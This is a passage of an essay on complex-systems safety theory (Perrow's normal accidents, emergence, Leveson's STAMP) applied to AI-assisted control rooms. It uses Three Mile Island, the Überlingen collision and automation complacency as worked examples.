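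Cilliers thought that a system needs both dampening and reinforcing feedback loops. The automatic shutdown is a dampening loop because it stops the transfer when gas builds up, which lets the gas disperse. A reinforcing loop could start if operators lost faith in the AI system and stopped reporting its errors. The supplier would then have no reports to act on, the errors would continue, and operators would lose more faith.

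Dekker and colleagues illustrate dependence on history with an accident in Taipei, in which the crew of flight SQ006 tried to take off from a closed runway. The airport's lighting and signs were deficient, and one critical taxiway light had burnt out. Dekker and colleagues trace these deficiencies to Taiwan's exclusion from the United Nations, which put its airports outside the formal reach of international design rules. This is hard to accept without a comparison, because bulbs also burn out at airports that follow the rules. The chapter from the Australian Institute of Health & Safety gives a more convincing example, the Pike River coal mine disaster in New Zealand. The country had repealed its coal-mining act and closed its mining inspectorate in the early 1990s, long before the accident, and this influenced how the company designed, built and managed the mine.

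### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Cilliers's list describes complex systems in general but doesn't identify which of them are dangerous. The organisational theorist Charles Perrow had already proposed a way to identify them. He wrote a paper for the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, and *Normal accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) called the event a "normal accident". His encyclopaedia entry *Accidents, Normal* later summarised the theory, which classifies systems by two variables.

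One variable is how a system's parts interact. A failure in a linear system affects the next step in a visible order, while a failure in a complex system can affect parts that seem unrelated.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Position of parts | Apart | Close together |
| Connections | Each serves one purpose | One part serves several others, which all suffer if it fails |
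| Subsystems | Separate | Interconnected |
| Feedback loops | Few | Many |
| Controls | Separate, with one purpose each | Several, which affect one another |
| Information about the process | Direct | Indirect |
| Staff's understanding of the process | Extensive | Limited |

The other variable is coupling, which is how quickly and directly a change in one part forces a change in another. In a tightly coupled system, work cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order, only one method works, and supplies, equipment and staff have little slack. The only buffers are those the designers built in. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause, change the order or improvise a substitute.

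Complexity and coupling are independent. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, since its failure is easy to understand but impossible to contain. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can stand in for an absent one and the order of courses is flexible. Chemical plants and nuclear power stations are both complex and tightly coupled. Chemical plants are complex partly because they use waste heat from one stage to warm another. Perrow's entry lists mining as a linear system, and this mostly fits the longwall cycle, in which each shift had to deal with problems left by the previous one.

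Perrow starts from the premise that nothing people design, build or run is perfect. Equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and the design itself can all fail, so engineers add alarms, buffers and spare capacity to cope with the failures they expect. In a complex system, however, two or more small failures will occasionally combine in a way that no designer or trainer anticipated. The combination gets past the safeguards and confuses the operators, and if the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because the possibility is built into the system, even if it happens very rarely.

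Perrow calls these events system accidents and distinguishes them from component-failure accidents, which are far more common and which he considers preventable. McDermid, Burton and colleagues (2021) make a similar distinction in *Safer Complex Systems*. They do not count it as a systemic failure when an aircraft's tyre bursts on landing because bad manufacturing made the brake seize.

Complex and tightly coupled systems also need both central control and local discretion, which conflict. Control has to be central because tight coupling leaves no time to consult and only the top levels have a complete view. But the people close to the process need discretion, because only they can make sense of the unexpected interactions that complexity produces. Perrow doubted that one organisation could have both, and he found no clear solution short of an expensive redesign. He advised redesigning, sharply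 scaling back or abandoning systems that could kill hundreds of people at once.

### Three Mile Island

The accident began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, in the second of the station's two reactors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes most of the sequence.

1. The main pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The steam generators draw heat from the reactor, so the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically.
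2. The fuel went on giving off heat, as it does after any shutdown. Emergency pumps started, but closed valves blocked both of their lines. An operator saw that the pumps were running and missed the two lights for the closed valves, one of which was behind a maintenance tag.
3. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose and a relief valve opened, as it should. When the pressure fell again, the valve stuck open.
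4. A light in the control room led the staff to believe that the valve had closed. The President's Commission found that this light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close.
5. Cooling water poured out as steam. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor vessel, because in normal operation the vessel was always full. The staff relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure, and that level was high.
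6. Fearing that the pressuriser would fill completely, the staff cut back the emergency cooling water. They also switched off the reactor's coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The water in the vessel dropped and the core overheated.

The leak went on for more than two hours. According to Perrow, over half of the core melted, and all of it could have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong. Little radioactivity escaped. The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people in the area received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray.

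Perrow counts four failures, which seem to be the stopped pumps, the closed valves, the stuck valve and the misleading light. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together they created a reinforcing loop. As water escaped, pockets of steam formed in the cooling system and made the pressuriser reading misleading. The staff responded to the reading as they had been trained, by cutting the water supply, which left less water and created more steam.

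This sequence shows several features of complex interaction, most obviously indirect information, since the staff could see neither the valve nor the water and had to infer the state of both. The relief valve was open, so an account in which it was closed would be false. This limits the claim by Dekker and colleagues that there is no procedure for deciding which account of an accident is correct. Their claim is more plausible when applied to emphasis, because the same facts support a story about a valve, the design of a control panel or training, and an investigator has to choose.

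### The dispute over inevitability

Researchers in a rival school, high-reliability theory, were more hopeful. Roberts, La Porte, Consolini and others emphasised thorough training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level of the organisation. If they are right, an organisation can run hazardous technology safely despite its complexity.

Scott Sagan compared the two theories by applying both to accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. According to Perrow, Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate. Training was often ineffective, and staff often failed to learn from accidents or drew harmful lessons, because the groups involved had their own interests to protect. Perrow had a stake in this conclusion, and near misses are ambiguous evidence because each shows both that the safeguards nearly failed and that something prevented a nuclear catastrophe.

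It is also unclear whether Sagan's explanation still supports Perrow's theory. Perrow treats group interests and the limits of human reasoning as further reasons why accidents in these systems are inevitable. Hopkins replies in *The limits of normal accident theory* that such additions replace the theory instead of expanding it. This seems right, at least about group interests. People hide mistakes and compete for budgets in linear, loosely coupled organisations too, so an accident caused by such behaviour is no evidence for a theory about complexity and coupling.

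Hopkins also objects that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents. Perrow more or less concedes this. He writes that people made large, avoidable mistakes in the Bhopal chemical disaster, the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, so none of these was really a system accident.

A more damaging objection is that the theory's concepts are ill-defined, which leaves it unclear what the theory covers. Perrow doesn't specify how many feedback loops make a system complex or what length of delay makes coupling tight. An analyst who already knows about an accident could easily call the system complex because the accident surprised people, and then the theory could never be wrong. A fair test would have to rate many plants for complexity and coupling, then count their later accidents. Perrow cites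 work by Wolf and Berniker that found a way to measure both in the petroleum industry, and he says the results support the theory. He also complains that investigators blame whatever conditions they find after an accident, while nobody looks at the plants that had the same conditions and no accident.

The theory's main example is also in dispute. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, contrasts Perrow's view that some major accidents are inevitable for technological reasons with another explanation. Much about the accident supports an explanation based on management. Three of the four failures had happened before, so the industry had chances to learn from them. The station's emergency procedure did not say that coolant would keep escaping through a stuck relief valve until someone closed a second valve behind it. Even Perrow remarks that people at all levels of the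 company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but he argues that trying harder would have made an accident less likely without ruling it out.

Both sides can accept that answer, so they disagree only about how low the risk can go. McDermid and colleagues report that long-term safety management has steadily reduced accidents and deaths in some industries. Perrow agrees that flying has become safer and notes that most hazardous systems have become more linear or more loosely coupled. He was also surprised that the many computer failures that came with the date change in 2000 stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

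In Nancy Leveson's model, as the Australian Institute of Health & Safety presents it, accidents occur when an organisation fails to control the interactions between parts. Each level, from legislators down to the people running the process, constrains the level below and needs feedback from it. At Three Mile Island, a light connected to the valve itself would have supplied the missing feedback. An engineer can use the model without scoring a power station's complexity or deciding whether it counts as "complex". Its weakness, as Perrow would point out, is that people cannot constrain interactions they have not foreseen.

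### How safeguards add interactions

Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that the usual precautions can create new kinds of accident by adding complexity. He cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Dekker and colleagues extend the point to procedures, policies and professional specialisms, which all create new relationships in the system. Sagan argues that backup systems may do more harm than good.

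Arithmetic shows why this is possible. In a system with six parts, each part can interact with five others. Multiplying six by five counts every pair twice, so there are 15 possible pairs. A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2. If the company adds two safeguards, the system has eight parts and 28 possible pairs. Of the 13 new pairs, 12 link a safeguard to an existing part and one links the two safeguards to each other.

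| Possible combinations | Six parts | Eight parts |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 15 | 28 |
| Groups of three | 20 | 56 |
| Groups of four | 15 | 70 |

The number of parts has grown by a third, but the number of pairs has nearly doubled. There are almost five times as many groups of four, the size of the combination at Three Mile Island. No team could write and rehearse a procedure for each group.

These figures are only a crude indicator of complexity, because they count possible interactions rather than actual ones. Eight machines in a row, each affecting only the next, have seven links rather than the possible 28. The total also depends on how the analyst divides the system. If one of the six parts is "the crew", counting its three members separately raises the number of parts to eight, although the system itself has not changed.

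McDermid and colleagues hold that a system's complexity depends on the nature of its interactions, not on its size, so a small system can be complex. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to a few short rules about their neighbours. The patterns that develop are very hard to foresee from these rules.

The count also leaves out any good a safeguard does. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required stronger equipment, better instruments, more training and at least two resident inspectors near each plant, all of which added parts and connections. The NRC maintains that these changes have reduced the risk to the public. Although this is the regulator's judgement of its own work, it illustrates that a new connection can transmit a correction as well as a fault. McDermid and colleagues suggest steering a complex system with modest, continuous changes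 instead of large ones, because its response is hard to predict. For safeguards, this would mean adding one at a time and watching what operators do with it before adding the next.

### Opaque models and complex systems

Flehmig and colleagues think AI makes the problem harder. Conventional software, however advanced, follows rules that people wrote, whereas an AI system derives its own rules by optimising an objective, such as forecast accuracy on past data, and people often cannot interpret the result. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why AI systems fail without human-machine collaboration* likewise reports that even the designers often cannot state the rules behind a decision. It quotes an academic who expects transparency to become "increasingly impossible" and wants organisations to design systems that actively support human oversight.

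This kind of opacity is a property of a single component and complexity is a property of the whole system, so either can occur without the other. The system at Three Mile Island was complex even though its pumps, valves and lights were of a kind engineers could take apart and explain. The MASAI screening trial was close to the reverse. Radiologists could not trace its AI system's scores back to readable rules, but under a fixed rule each score determined whether one or two readers were assigned. The trial's results from 2025 and 2026 are good field evidence that an opaque model can work safely in an orderly process.

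They are weaker evidence about control rooms, because screening is loosely coupled. An examination can wait, and another radiologist can look at it. PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a review of Perrow's book for health professionals, suggests that many health-care organisations are complex in Perrow's sense but that only hospitals are tightly coupled. Operators with 200 seconds before an automatic shutdown have much less chance to recover from a misunderstanding.

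An opaque model directly affects two rows of Perrow's table because it gives operators indirect information and limits their understanding. The other rows depend on how the organisation connects the model to everything else, including its data. Flehmig and colleagues define an AI system broadly enough to include the software that prepares the input. In the hydrogen control room, data might pass from sensors through a network and a cleaning program to the model, whose forecast then appears on a display. Suppose a technician changes the cleaning program to fill any gap with the last valid reading, because gaps used to crash the software. If a sensor then fails during a leak, the program keeps sending the model a normal reading, and the model forecasts no danger.

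Much like the staff at Three Mile Island, the operator then has a display that shows an earlier step in the chain, not the state of the process. Making the model fully readable would not help, because the model is working correctly. The remedy is to label filled-in readings on the screen or have the technician tell the control room about the update.

A model that keeps learning in use adds another feedback loop, and McDermid and colleagues consider even small systems of this kind likely to be complex. Each time an operator closes a valve after a warning, the gas stays below the limit. If the model learns from those records, it may treat the warnings as false alarms and give fewer of them, until it misses a leak. Its behaviour would then depend on its own past successes. A supplier can avoid this by freezing the model or by marking the records in which somebody intervened.

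AI can also reduce danger in Perrow's terms. A forecast that arrives 200 seconds ahead gives operators extra time, which loosens the coupling between a leak and a shutdown. Air traffic control became somewhat more loosely coupled in a similar way, after rules on separation and narrow routes became practicable. Adding a forecasting system to a control room therefore makes interactions more complex while loosening the coupling, and Perrow's scheme gives no way to weigh one change against the other.

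The balance may shift when several AI tools report to the same operator. Five tools that each either alert or stay silent can produce 32 patterns. One is complete silence and five are single alerts, so procedures written for each alert separately don't cover the other 26. Some of those 26 will also mislead the operator. For example, if a gas forecaster and a leak detector read the same faulty sensor, they raise the alarm together, and the operator may mistake one fault for two independent confirmations.

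Flehmig and colleagues warn that extra monitoring can increase overall risk if it comes with poor explanations or makes the operator's task harder. They support this with a worked example, which they acknowledge is not a formal validation. A simple calculation shows that the extra difficulty for the operator doesn't have to be large to increase the risk. In the earlier illustration, an AI system misses 5 per cent of hazards and the operator independently misses 10 per cent, so both miss 0.5 per cent. If a monitoring tool reduces the AI system's misses to 3 per cent but its alerts distract the operator, whose miss rate rises to 20 per cent, both now miss 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.6 per cent. The pair has become less safe although the AI system has improved. The tool helps only if the operator's miss rate stays below about 16.7 per cent, which the company can check only by testing operators with all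 the alerts switched on.

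## Emergence and safety as a property of the whole

Here, a property or behaviour is emergent if a system has it as a whole, no part has it alone, and it arises from interactions between the parts. The share of hazards that an operator and an AI system both miss is an example, because it depends on how each affects the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes emergent things as depending on their parts while having some autonomy from them. Philosophers disagree about what this autonomy is. The most modest answer is nominal emergence, Mark Bedau's term in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* for a whole having a kind of property that its parts cannot have. For example, a circle has a shape, but its points do not. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, objects that filing cabinets and decks of cards would then have plenty of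 emergent properties. Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological*, similarly objects that such definitions make ordinary properties emergent. Safety is certainly emergent in this sense, but so is almost every other property an engineer might care about.

### Weak and strong emergence

Chalmers distinguishes strong from weak emergence, which people often confuse. A phenomenon is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from the facts about the parts, and weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected given the principles that govern the parts.

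Bedau calls the behaviour of a whole weakly emergent if it can be derived from complete knowledge of the parts, but only by simulation, which means working through every interaction step by step. This definition does not depend on anyone's expectations. He illustrates it with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off. A living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Three living cells in a row flip between vertical and horizontal for ever. But the R pentomino, a pattern of five cells, grows rapidly and throws off smaller patterns that glide away across the grid. It is not apparent from the rules whether it grows for ever. The only way to find out is to run the game, and the pattern settles down after 1,103 steps.

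Bedau contrasts this with a simpler rule, under which a dead cell comes alive next to any living one and then never dies. Anyone can see without running it that a single living cell will spread into an ever larger square. The R pentomino has no such shortcut, however clever the observer, so even an imaginary calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through its steps. Bedau accepts that this is a matter of degree, since some behaviour has a shortcut in principle but not in practice.

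Critics suspect that this is only a fact about human knowledge. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports such an objection from the philosopher Jessica Wilson and others, and responds with a metaphysical interpretation. Huneman argues that the lack of a shortcut is objective because it does not depend on anyone's cognitive abilities. A safety engineer does not need to settle this dispute, since both sides agree that running the whole system gives the answer.

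Strong emergence is far more controversial than weak emergence. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of it, while Bedau finds no evidence that it plays any role in contemporary science. In *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Wilson (2024) accepts both weak and strong emergence and argues that some free will is strongly emergent.

Safety science needs only the weak form of emergence. An analyst who knew exactly how every valve, sensor, program and person at the hydrogen terminal would respond to the others could step through the evening and watch the explosion develop. If accidents were strongly emergent, this would not work, and no model built from the parts could be relied on to show one. The argument also covers the operators, who are conscious and perhaps have free will of Wilson's kind, because they are themselves parts of the system. An analyst who knows how they behave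 does not need to know how their minds arise from their brains, which is a question about a lower level.

Safety researchers often use "emergence" in an even weaker sense. In *Modelling and simulation of complex sociotechnical systems*, Hettinger, Kirlik and colleagues (2015) hold that safety emerges from interactions between components and does not reside in any one of them, yet they consider some of those interactions easy to predict. If a plant cuts the number of trained workers on a risky job and also demands faster production, it is obvious without a simulation that safety will suffer. A result this easy to derive is not weakly emergent by Bedau's strict test. Hettinger and colleagues recommend simulation for less obvious effects, partly because it would be unethical to degrade the communications and staffing of a working petrochemical plant to see what happens.

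### Emergent and unanticipated

The definition by Flehmig and colleagues requires both that behaviour arise from interactions between components and that it be "novel" and "unanticipated". These two conditions often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

Traffic gridlock is the clearest example of an emergent property that is not surprising. Leveson (2020) points out in *Safety III* that nobody can predict gridlock by examining cars one at a time, because it depends on the number of lanes, the hour, and how many drivers have learned to avoid that hour. Yet it happens on the same Seattle motorway every weekday. A single component can also surprise people without any significant interaction.

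| | People expect it | Nobody expects it |
|---|---|---|
| It arises in one part | A pump seal wears out at the end of its rated life | A new valve cracks because of a hidden flaw in the metal |
| It arises from interactions | Rush-hour traffic comes to a standstill | Two safeguards, each sound alone, block each other during a leak |

If surprise were part of the definition, a hazard would stop being emergent as soon as a safety team wrote it down, even though nothing in the control room had changed. Bedau leaves the observer's surprise out of his classification for a similar reason, because he wants an objective notion of emergence. The rest of Flehmig and colleagues' definition is more useful to an assessor, since it implies that testing the parts separately is not enough.

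### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Leveson, an engineer who helped to write several major accident reports, bases much of her work on the difference between reliability and safety. A component is reliable to the extent that it performs its specified function for a specified time under specified conditions, so reliability can be a property of a single part. Safety is freedom from losses that the system's stakeholders consider unacceptable, and it depends on what surrounds the part. A gun is as reliable in a crowded shopping centre as in an empty desert, but firing it in the shopping centre is less safe.

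Her main example is an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in a storm. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft on the runway but is dangerous in the air, so the software blocked it until certain conditions showed that the aircraft had landed. Those conditions did not hold in the heavy rain. When the crew tried to reverse the engines, the software worked as specified and prevented them, and the aircraft ran into a mound at the end of the runway.

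The fault did lie in one part, the software's specification, but no test of the software against that specification would have found it. The specification was wrong only in relation to a wet runway and a crew who needed to stop. The Ariane 5 rocket is an even clearer case. Its guidance unit had worked safely in Ariane 4 but contributed to the loss of Ariane 5 on its first launch, because the new rocket flew a different trajectory.

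*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies this lesson to AI, using Leveson's formulation that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". It is not sufficient because the hydrogen forecaster could predict perfectly whether gas will pass the limit in 200 seconds and still fail to keep a second terminal safe. If operators there need 300 seconds to reach and close the valve, every warning will arrive too late. Reliability is not necessary either, because a forecaster that often misses leaks does little harm if an independent shutdown catches them all.

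Reliability still matters. Leveson herself says that until recently it was a reasonable stand-in for safety, because most accidents involved a component that had failed. The hydrogen shutdown also protects people only if it works when needed.

### Safety as a control problem

If safety arises from interactions, something has to keep those interactions within limits. This is the idea behind Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It has five main elements:

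- A safety constraint is a limit that the system must respect. Aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, for instance, and hydrogen must not build up around a ship.
- A controller is a person, program or organisation that enforces the constraint.
- A control action is what the controller does to the process, such as closing a valve.
- Feedback is the information that comes back about the effect.
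- A process model is the controller's picture of how the process works and what state it is in. In a person it is usually called a mental model.

Accidents often happen because the controller's process model no longer matches the process. The controller can then act sensibly on a false belief and cause harm. Dobbe lists the errors that result. In the control room, an operator might open a valve on a leaking line, fail to close one, close it too late, or reopen it too soon.

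The same loop repeats at each level above the operator, where control actions include staffing, training and regulations, and feedback includes incident reports. "Control" here covers engineering features such as interlocks as well as insurance, law, professional culture and self-interest.

The higher levels matter because one decision there can weaken many safeguards at once. Leveson describes how the plant at Bhopal had a refrigeration unit, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas, a flare tower to burn it and a water curtain to knock it down. Anyone who multiplied the chances of each device failing would have concluded that a major release was practically impossible. But falling demand had led the company to cut costs, and this was a common cause of failure that did not appear on any diagram of the equipment. The company switched off the refrigeration unit, and the scrubber and flare tower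 were both out of action for lack of maintenance.

STAMP is hard to refute because anyone can describe any accident afterwards as a failure to enforce some constraint. Its value depends on whether it leads people to ask better questions before an accident happens. Engineers use STPA, a hazard analysis based on STAMP, for this purpose.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft over Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Both had been flying level at 36,000 feet under the control of the Zurich centre, and both carried working collision-avoidance equipment.

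The equipment, called TCAS, tracks the radio transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates the time to their closest approach. At high altitude, it announces traffic when 48 seconds remain and issues a resolution advisory at 35 seconds. The advisory tells the crew to climb or descend, and the units in the two aircraft coordinate so that one goes up and the other down. The US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* explains that the designers expected crews to obey at once, without asking air traffic control, and to inform the controller when they had time.

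| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits |
| 43 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, while the controller is busy at another screen |
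| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot noticed the contradiction and pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb. He was told that the controller was guiding them down. Five seconds before the impact, he pointed out the climb command again.

Either source of instructions alone could probably have prevented the collision, which happened because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an aviation company's blog post, quotes the German investigators' report as concluding that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The recorded altitudes suggest that the controller's instruction would have worked too, though with less margin than he should have left. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the moment of impact, so if the Boeing had stayed level,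 the two would have crossed about 1,100 feet apart.

In STAMP's terms, the controllers had incompatible process models. The air traffic controller in Zurich did not know that TCAS had issued advisories, because he could learn of them only from the crews. TCAS coordinated the two aircraft on the assumption that both crews would comply, and it received no information about his instruction. The Tupolev's crew regarded the air traffic controller as the higher authority. Their operations manual described controllers' instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional instrument, and the manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. The Boeing operator's manual followed clear American guidance to obey the advisory.

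The controller was also working alone that night, and had to move between two screens ten feet apart once an unexpected flight came in to land at a nearby airport. Maintenance had disabled both the visual conflict alert on his radar and the main telephone system, and someone had programmed the backup telephones incorrectly. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger on his screen and called Zurich three times without getting through. He could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but regulations required him to coordinate with Zurich first.

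The German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) lists two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the advisory. The systemic causes it lists include contradictory regulations on TCAS and a management that had tolerated single-controller night shifts for years. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the Boeing's pilots were the only party to escape criticism. The FAA reports that investigators found that both crews had followed the procedures they were trained in. These findings are compatible because the Tupolev's descent helped to cause the collision, while the crew's manual explains why a competent crew would choose to descend.

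Überlingen is a less pure example of emergence than Warsaw because several parts had failed or were switched off. Repairing the telephones might have prevented this collision, but TCAS and controllers could still have given pilots contradictory instructions on another night. MiGFlug reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization resolved such conflicts in November 2003 by giving TCAS advisories precedence over controllers' instructions.

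TCAS was not AI, but the arrangement was much like an AI-assisted operation. A hydrogen operator could face the same choice if the forecaster warned of gas while a supervisor on the telephone insisted that the transfer continue. In aviation, TCAS advisories should take precedence because TCAS coordinates both aircraft, and it is dangerous if only one complies. That rule does not automatically apply to a gas forecast, which does not coordinate anyone's actions and which an operator may have good reason to distrust. But in both settings, people need to decide before an alarm sounds whether the system or the person takes precedence.

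### Complacency around a reliable AI system

Flehmig and colleagues illustrate emergence with complacency, the tendency to check automation less when it has usually been right. They write that a culture of complacency can arise unexpectedly when "untrained, inattentive operators" use a highly reliable AI system. They present no data for this example.

The example assumes part of what it is meant to explain. If the operators are inattentive from the start, their inattention is a property of the operators, and an assessor could find it by testing them without the AI system. A better example begins with trained and attentive operators who check the sensors themselves whenever the AI system is silent. Month after month, they find nothing. Checking takes effort, so they do a little less of it, and nothing bad follows. New colleagues learn the habit from them, and eventually a manager notices that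 the checks never find anything and removes the time for them from the schedule. The operators would have stayed alert with a less reliable AI system, so their inattention arises from the interaction between them and this one.

As a hypothetical example of such a loop, suppose operators begin by checking 90 per cent of the cases in which the AI system raises no alert, and this rate falls by 5 per cent of its current value each month. Whenever the AI system misses a problem, the miss prompts operators to return to checking 90 per cent, whether or not they caught it.

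| | AI system misses one leak a year | AI system misses one leak every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Share of silences checked when the miss comes | 49% | 26% |
| Chance that the operators miss the leak too | 51% | 74% |
| Leaks that both miss, per year | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The AI system has become twice as good, but the number of leaks that get past both the system and its operators has fallen by only 28 per cent, because the operators' attention has longer to fade between near misses. Complacency offsets only part of the improvement here, but the outcome would be worse if attention fell faster or if a near miss did not restore it.

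There is good evidence for a loop of this shape in an organisation, though not one built around AI. Leveson analyses the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 as a set of interlocking feedback loops. Engineers found and fixed problems, which encouraged a belief that the important ones had been fixed. NASA, the US space agency, had declared the shuttle "operational" and shrunk or merged several of its safety groups. Budget cuts had reduced the programme's purchasing power by 40 per cent over a decade, and pressure to launch on schedule pushed safety work further down the list. Because accidents are rare, nothing happened for a long time, and the quiet seemed to confirm that the reductions were harmless. (How working practice drifts towards the limit under such pressure is a subject of its own.)

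Evidence from automated systems mostly concerns individuals. Dobbe discusses a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, in which a Tesla on "Autopilot" drove into a lorry crossing the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's design had permitted the driver to rely too heavily on the automation and to disengage from driving for long periods. The automation was neither designed nor able to recognise a crossing lorry. The system is now old, but the finding bears on emergence because the board linked the overreliance to the car's design as well as the driver, and a different design could have made overreliance harder.

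The mammography experiment with planted errors also fits, but every participant saw the correct suggestions first, so it cannot show how much seeing them first contributed. It also measured something closer to automation bias than to a slow decline in checking. Neither this experiment nor the 2026 simulation of a voice-based diagnostic assistant followed a department over time.

There is good evidence that individuals rely too much on automated systems. This overreliance could plausibly grow into a culture of complacency, but the evidence for that is much weaker. A convincing test would follow many control rooms for years, with AI systems of different reliability, and record how often operators made independent checks. It would also have to record staffing and targets, because the *Columbia* accident suggests that managers can produce complacency that looks as if the AI caused it.

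Complacency meets only half of the paper's definition of emergence. It depends on the interaction between people and a machine, but nobody who has read these investigations should call it unanticipated. A company that installs a very reliable warning system can expect complacency and plan for it, for instance by inserting practice leaks that the AI system is set to ignore.

### "Emergent capabilities" of language models

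Flehmig and colleagues write that AI systems, unlike conventional software, can show "emergent capabilities". Their example is that language models designed to generate text later turned out to be able to give instructions for making biological weapons. This is a serious concern, but a different kind of emergence.

Language model researchers generally use "emergent" to describe abilities that larger models have and smaller ones of similar design lack. Such an ability belongs to a single component of the socio-technical system, so a tester can find it by questioning the model without involving any operator, procedure or employer. This kind of test cannot reveal complacency, which develops only in people who have worked with the system for some time.

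The word suits both cases because whether a property is emergent depends on the level chosen. Chalmers lists neural networks among the standard examples, since their complicated behaviour arises from simple units. A model's ability to write instructions is plausibly emergent relative to those units, but relative to a control room it is a property of one part, like the strength of a pump. Whether it leads to harm still depends on the larger system, including who has access to the model and what safeguards surround it.

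The example therefore shows only that developers can be surprised by what a component can do, which is a reason to test components thoroughly. The paper needs it to show that AI-assisted operations have the kind of emergent properties that cause accidents even when each part works properly. The example is barely relevant to the hydrogen forecaster, which can only predict whether gas will pass a limit. It would matter more if the company replaced the forecaster with a general language model that could also answer questions and draft procedures.

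### Whether emergence excuses poor analysis

Calling an accident emergent may seem to mean that nobody could have explained or prevented it. Some writing on safety encourages this reading. Leveson quotes the safety theorist Erik Hollnagel as claiming that in a growing number of cases known processes cannot explain what happened, and that emergence "cannot be explained in terms of causality".

She flatly rejects this, arguing that interactions cause emergent outcomes. In 40 years, the only accidents she has found that known processes could not explain were a few that were badly investigated and some older ones that involved physics nobody yet understood. Even then, engineers did not have to wait for an explanation. For example, they fitted relief valves to steam boilers before they had the science of thermodynamics.

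Leveson's paper is a polemic, and she and Hollnagel disagree less than it suggests. In a passage she quotes, Hollnagel also writes that emergent events can be explained, but that they need a different kind of explanation because a simple chain of causes will not do. Leveson agrees that such a chain is inadequate. Her 40 years of experience are also in explaining events after they happen, which is easier than predicting them. She concedes that engineers now build systems with too many possible states to test exhaustively, and that some behaviour will surprise them in use.

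Emergence can therefore excuse a company for not foreseeing every combination of events, but not for failing to examine interactions at all, since the concept is itself a reason to examine them. At Überlingen, nobody could have been expected to predict that telephone maintenance, a late flight and a lone controller would coincide on one night. But anyone who had compared the Tupolev's manual with the Boeing's would have seen that the two crews had opposite orders for the same emergency. There had also been a warning. MiGFlug mentions a near-collision between two Japan Airlines aircraft in 2001, after which Japanese investigators asked for the same change to the rules, in a report that came out eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

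## Non-linearity and disproportionate effects

At Überlingen, two safeguards cancelled each other out, although each could probably have prevented the collision on its own. Their joint effect was not the sum of their separate effects, which is one of two ways a system can be non-linear.

A linear relation between a cause and its effect passes two tests, provided the analyst measures both as changes from the normal state. It is proportional, so doubling the cause doubles the effect. It is also additive, so two causes acting together produce the sum of what each produces alone. If f(x) is the effect of a cause x, then for any number a and any second cause y,

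f(ax) = a × f(x) and f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y).

A relation that fails either test is non-linear. Power lines, for example, consume reactive power, which supports the voltage but does no work for customers. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), this consumption grows with the square of the current, so sending 10 per cent more power takes 21 per cent more reactive power (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21). Sending 20 per cent more takes 44 per cent more, which is more than twice the increase for 10 per cent.

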